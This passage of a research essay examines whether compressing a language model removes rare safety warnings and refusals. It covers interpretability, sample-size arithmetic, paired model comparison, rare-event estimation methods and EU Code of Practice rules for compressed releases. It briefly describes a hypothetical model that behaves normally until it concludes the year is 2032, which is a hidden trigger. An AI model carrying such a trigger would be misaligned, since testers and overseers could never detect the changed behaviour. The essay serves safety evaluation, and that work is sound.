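Other researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are understandable enough to make a separate dictionary unnecessary. This would solve the problem of omissions, because a network's neurons can all be listed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by 2.9%. They chose which activations to remove separately for each input,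 so a neuron that fired strongly on a rare hazard would have stayed on. The 2.9% is still an average, however, and could hide a larger rise on rare inputs.

With neurons, rare concepts are more likely to be missing from the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role involving tornadoes, which a short label could easily omit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatically generated label for this neuron leaves out the name.

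### What a missing feature tells a reviewer

Failing to find a concept in a feature dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it if the dictionary covers little of what the model represents. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents the danger of bromide, then searches a dictionary for a matching feature and finds none. If the dictionary has features for 90% of what the model represents, the chance falls to about 9%. If it has features for only 9%, the share Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data, the chance falls only to about 48%. Dictionaries probably cover a smaller share of rare concepts than of concepts in general.

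A second dictionary might give a different answer, since Borobia and colleagues found little overlap between dictionaries trained from different random starting points. Failing to find a concept in several dictionaries would be somewhat more informative than failing to find it in one, but they would all give less weight to rare concepts.

Finding a feature is more useful than failing to find one. If a feature fires on the bromide question and turning it off removes the warning, the warning depends on that feature for that prompt, even if the dictionary lacks many other features. The reviewer can't assume that the warning depends on the same feature when a user words the question differently.

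When the reviewer already has a hazard in mind, a linear probe is usually a better first step than searching for a feature. If a probe can separate questions about dangerous salt substitutes from questions about safe ones, including substitutes it wasn't trained on, then the model's activations contain that information, though the model may not use it when it answers.

A reviewer could also test the dictionary directly by replacing the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it while the model answers the bromide question. If the warning disappears but the rest of the answer stays sensible, the dictionary has left out something the warning needs. Researchers already score dictionaries with the same replacement, measuring how much worse the model then predicts ordinary text.

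## How much testing would reveal a rare loss?

If a developer suspects that a compressed model has lost the bromide warning, a few dozen questions about salt substitutes will show whether it has. A loss that nobody suspects is much harder to find, because testers can only come across it by chance.

If a behaviour appears in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent replies all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

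n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

That means 299 replies for a behaviour that appears once in 100, about 30,000 for one in 10,000 and about three million for one in a million. By the same rule, if a model refuses all 313 prompts in a danger set, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of prompts of that kind.

One bad reply from a compressed model doesn't show that compression caused it. Suppose compression doubles the rate of some failure from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 235,000 replies from each model. The tester also has to recognise the failures, and an automatic judge that wrongly flags 1% of good replies would raise about 300 false alarms in 30,000 replies, alongside perhaps three real failures.

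### What a percentile bound leaves out

Researchers who test circuits for worst-case error face the same limit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts it takes to put an upper bound on a high percentile of a circuit's error. The tester measures the error on n prompts, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (P + ε)n, rounded up, as the bound, where P is the percentile as a fraction and ε is a small margin.

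With a slack of 0.005, testing 1,049 prompts gives an upper bound on the 99th-percentile error with 95% confidence. The bound is the sixth-largest error observed. About ten of the 1,049 errors should lie above the true 99th percentile, and the bound is too low only if fewer than six do, which has a 5% chance of happening.

The tester then knows that errors on about 99% of prompts are no larger than the bound, but not how large they are on the remaining 1%. If the circuit fails completely on one prompt in 10,000, the sample has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a slack of 0.0005 takes 31,236 prompts, and still leaves one prompt in 1,000 outside the bound's coverage.

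A tester could instead use the largest error in the sample as the bound. For the 99.99th percentile, this takes about 30,000 prompts at 95% confidence, the same number as under the 3/p rule. But the largest error can be far above the percentile, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

The prompts must also be independent. The main test of the name circuit built its million pairs from the same 1,000 prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples. That gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile and much less for more extreme percentiles.

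### Comparing the two models directly

A developer who has both the original and compressed models can run them on the same prompts and judge only the cases where their answers differ. Finding these cases doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the prompts can come straight from real use. Hooker and colleagues apply the same idea to images with their pruning identified exemplars.

Some compressed models disagree with the original quite often. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) simulated quantization of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy gave a different answer from the original on 5.0% of questions, although their accuracy was nearly identical (49.5% for the copy and 49.6% for the original). A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions.

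Suppose a developer runs an original model and its compressed copy on 30,000 prompts from real use, and they disagree on 5%. Suppose also that one prompt in 10,000 involves a hazard that the original warns about and the copy doesn't. The sample should contain about three of these prompts, and there is a 95% chance that it contains at least one. All of them will be among the 1,500 disagreements. The developer therefore has to judge 1,500 pairs of answers instead of 30,000 replies, for the same chance of finding the loss. With a disagreement rate d, the number of pairs to judge is about

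3d/p.

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of cases would now raise about 15 false alarms instead of 300. The developer still has to run both models on all 30,000 prompts, but that is usually much cheaper than having experts read the replies.

Testing both models on the same prompts also makes a change in accuracy easier to measure. If two models are each right 90% of the time and each answers a separate set of 10,000 prompts, the measured difference in accuracy typically varies by about 0.42 percentage points through chance. If both answer the same 10,000 prompts and 200 answers switch between right and wrong, the difference varies by only about 0.14 points. A developer using separate prompts would need nine times as many to get the same precision.

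Differences between multiple-choice answers are easy to spot, but two good written answers rarely match word for word. A developer can instead give the compressed model the original's reply and record the probability it assigns to each token. If the original assigned 95% to the first word of a warning and the compressed model assigns it 2%, the developer can see the loss without sampling any replies from the compressed model. Another option is to ask a third model whether the two answers give different advice. With either method, if replies are randomly sampled, the developer should also run the original twice to see how often its own replies conflict.

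Most disagreements will be harmless. Khan and T tested whether disagreement between an 8-bit copy and a lower-precision copy could predict which of the 8-bit copy's answers were wrong. On Qwen3-0.6B, disagreement scored 0.684, only about as well as the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty, which scored 0.682 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The developer could start with the disagreements where the original model was most confident, since those are harder to explain as near-ties between two answers. But if the original only narrowly favoured giving the warnings that were lost, the developer would reach them near the end of the review.

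The comparison can't reveal a loss on inputs that nobody sampled. If a hazard comes up once in a million prompts, a sample of 30,000 has a 97% chance of missing it. The comparison also doesn't detect hazards that both models overlook. A judge who doesn't know that bromide is poisonous may accept both answers. Average measures such as the flip rate and total variation use the same paired runs, but they can't replace reading the individual cases.

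### Making rare failures more common

Some failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Researchers can estimate how likely they are by sampling from a different distribution q, in which the failure is more common, and then correcting for the change. This is *importance sampling*. If p(x) is the normal probability of x, the estimate is

average of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) over samples x from q,

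where F(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. Their prompts were random tokens, such as English words in no particular order. The rare event was the model ranking a token they had chosen in advance as the most probable next token. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

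One method favours tokens that push the model towards the chosen output, treating each position in the prompt separately. Another changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours promising prompts. A third method records the model's final internal activity on ordinary prompts, rather than searching for prompts that trigger the output. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into more than four billion artificial ones, but the result is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

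In the four-layer model, the random walk did best. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 7 for the other search method and 9 for the recombined records, based on Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Giving every token the same estimate would be off by a factor of about 14. The three methods' errors are small enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but probably too large to detect a doubling. The errors would be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens.

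Importance sampling still has to find at least one failure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester who can't write convincing documents from 2032 would never trigger the change, but a method that examined the model's internals might detect it. At the time of the talk, importance sampling still outperformed the methods based on internal activity, and Hilton's group had moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

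For more realistic failures, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* keeps the prompt fixed and uses importance sampling on the replies. It draws them from a version of the model made unsafe by shifting its internal activity. Suppose half the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the normal model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The normal model's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would include about 250 harmful ones, whereas 500 from the normal model would probably include none.

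On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 such samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But some of the estimates are far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. The estimates also varied greatly with wording. For one request about making someone feel inferior, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 5 in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. A developer who tested only one wording before and after compression could therefore miss a large change for another wording.

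### Reaching a rare event in stages

A different approach breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. If a tenth of all cases pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for eight thresholds, one case in 100 million passes them all. At each stage, the method keeps the cases that passed and varies them slightly to produce new ones.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this method to the final internal activity of Wu and Hilton's small models, over the same range of probabilities. The paper's thresholds measure how close the chosen token is to overtaking its strongest rival. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method had the lowest error in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with the recombination method in the two-layer model. When underestimates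 counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate.

They also proposed a new way to score such estimates. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

This is Wu and Hilton's main loss when α = 2 and ε = 0. With those settings, an estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives only 1.4. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, which is a problem because search methods often return zero when they find no failures. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite, and lowering α to about 1.5 penalises underestimates and overestimates roughly equally. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably choose a higher α, since a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

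Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used stages in a way that requires only a model's replies. They generated prompts of 40 random tokens and looked for extremely long or repetitive answers. Each stage had 1,000 prompts, and the top tenth went on to the next. If the target is reached in stage m by n of the 1,000 prompts, the estimate is

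0.1^(m−1) × n/1,000.

For example, they scored Qwen3-14B's replies for repetition from 0 to 1, with a target of 0.99. The top tenth of the first 1,000 prompts scored at least 0.382. The top-tenth thresholds for the next two stages were 0.566 and 0.646, and about 410 of the 1,000 prompts in the fourth stage reached the target. The estimated share of prompts that reach the target is therefore 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000. This took 3,700 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would have found only one or two cases in that many runs.

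Across 12 models, the estimated failure rates ranged from about 0.02% to 100%. Eshra and colleagues checked four of the settings against ordinary sampling, and the average of five runs fell within the expected range in all four. But changing how they generated the random prompts sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold, so developers can't use the results to estimate how often these failures would occur in real use.

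This approach needs a score that shows how close a reply is to failing. A reply either warns about bromide or doesn't, but the probability the model assigns to the warning could serve as a continuous score.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Instead of searching for a rare failure, Jones and colleagues predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

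ψ = −log(−log p).

For the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. The forecast comes from fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extending it. If p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability, the line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if p is one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000, the line predicts about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

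Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. In a smaller test that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

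The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the trend continues. Compression could break the second assumption. If it removed one isolated warning and changed nothing else, the worst prompts in an ordinary test would not reveal the loss.

| Source | Rare event | Tested range | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen next token | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Best method off by a factor of about 5 (four-layer model) |
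| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen next token | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Lowest error in two of three models when both kinds of error count equally |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | A harmful reply to a given prompt | Checked mainly down to about 1 in 10,000 | Matches ordinary sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples |
| Eshra and colleagues | A very long or repetitive reply | 1 down to about 2 in 10,000 | Agrees with ordinary sampling in all four settings checked |
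| Jones and colleagues | A specific harmful answer to the worst prompt | 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |

No published work seems to have used any of these methods to measure the effect of compression. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes closest, because it tests both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. The smaller model was reportedly made in part by pruning and distilling the larger one. With 10,000 ordinary samples per request, the larger model gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and the smaller one to 99.5%. But the models also differ greatly in size and later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

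Importance sampling would suit such a comparison. A developer could sample one set of replies from an unsafe version of the original, then weight them by their probability under the original and under the compressed copy. Because both estimates would use the same replies, some of the sampling error would cancel in their ratio. The developer would still have to choose the prompts, but this method could reveal that a harmful reply to an everyday prompt had become ten times more likely, even if it was still too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

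### Which version should developers test?

These tests help little if developers run them on a different version from the one they release. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers often evaluate a model at full precision and assume that the results also apply to its quantized versions. Ferrara wants evaluations to state the precision and configuration of the model tested, which would take very little effort and let readers check whether the results apply to the version they use.

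Ferrara's own experiments give only limited evidence that quantization causes hidden harm. The quantized models he tested still refused harmful requests and did well on multiple-choice tests of bias, but 24–27% of their answers to open-ended questions contained stereotypes. That rate hardly changed across the levels of compression, and Ferrara says that whether bias rises with compression depends on which model judges the answers. The case for stating which version of a model was tested doesn't depend on this result, since Kadadekar found that some quantized models had lost more than half their refusals.

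A useful record of a compressed model would include more than the number of bits. Kadadekar's four-bit models behaved very differently depending on the quantization method, and Ferrara reports that the stated precision can understate the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14. The record would identify the exact model file, the compression method and its calibration data. It would also list any reductions in memory or compute made while the model runs, such as a quantized key-value cache or fewer active experts, because these can change refusals without changing the file.

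The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most capable models, and a developer could reasonably read it as covering a compressed release. Its recitals and its commitments on identifying risks don't mention quantized or distilled versions, but it says that risk assessment should consider the computing resources available when a model runs, because these can affect how well safety measures work. It also requires continued assessment after release and recognises the importance of cooperating with companies that modify a model.

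Other provisions might reduce the testing that such a release receives. The code has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers don't need independent outside evaluators for a model already shown to be comparably safe. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that once a company has shown its largest model to be safe, it would have little extra to do for smaller models with similar safety measures.

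The code gives outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures. That makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether refusals and warnings survive in the compressed version that people use.

An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that two models are judged similarly safe based on comparable benchmark results and similar architecture. A quantized copy would probably pass that test easily, because quantization leaves the architecture unchanged and often barely affects benchmark scores. Regulators could also ask for a paired comparison, in which the developer reports how many prompts it used, how often the two versions disagreed, and what reviewers found when they read the disagreements.
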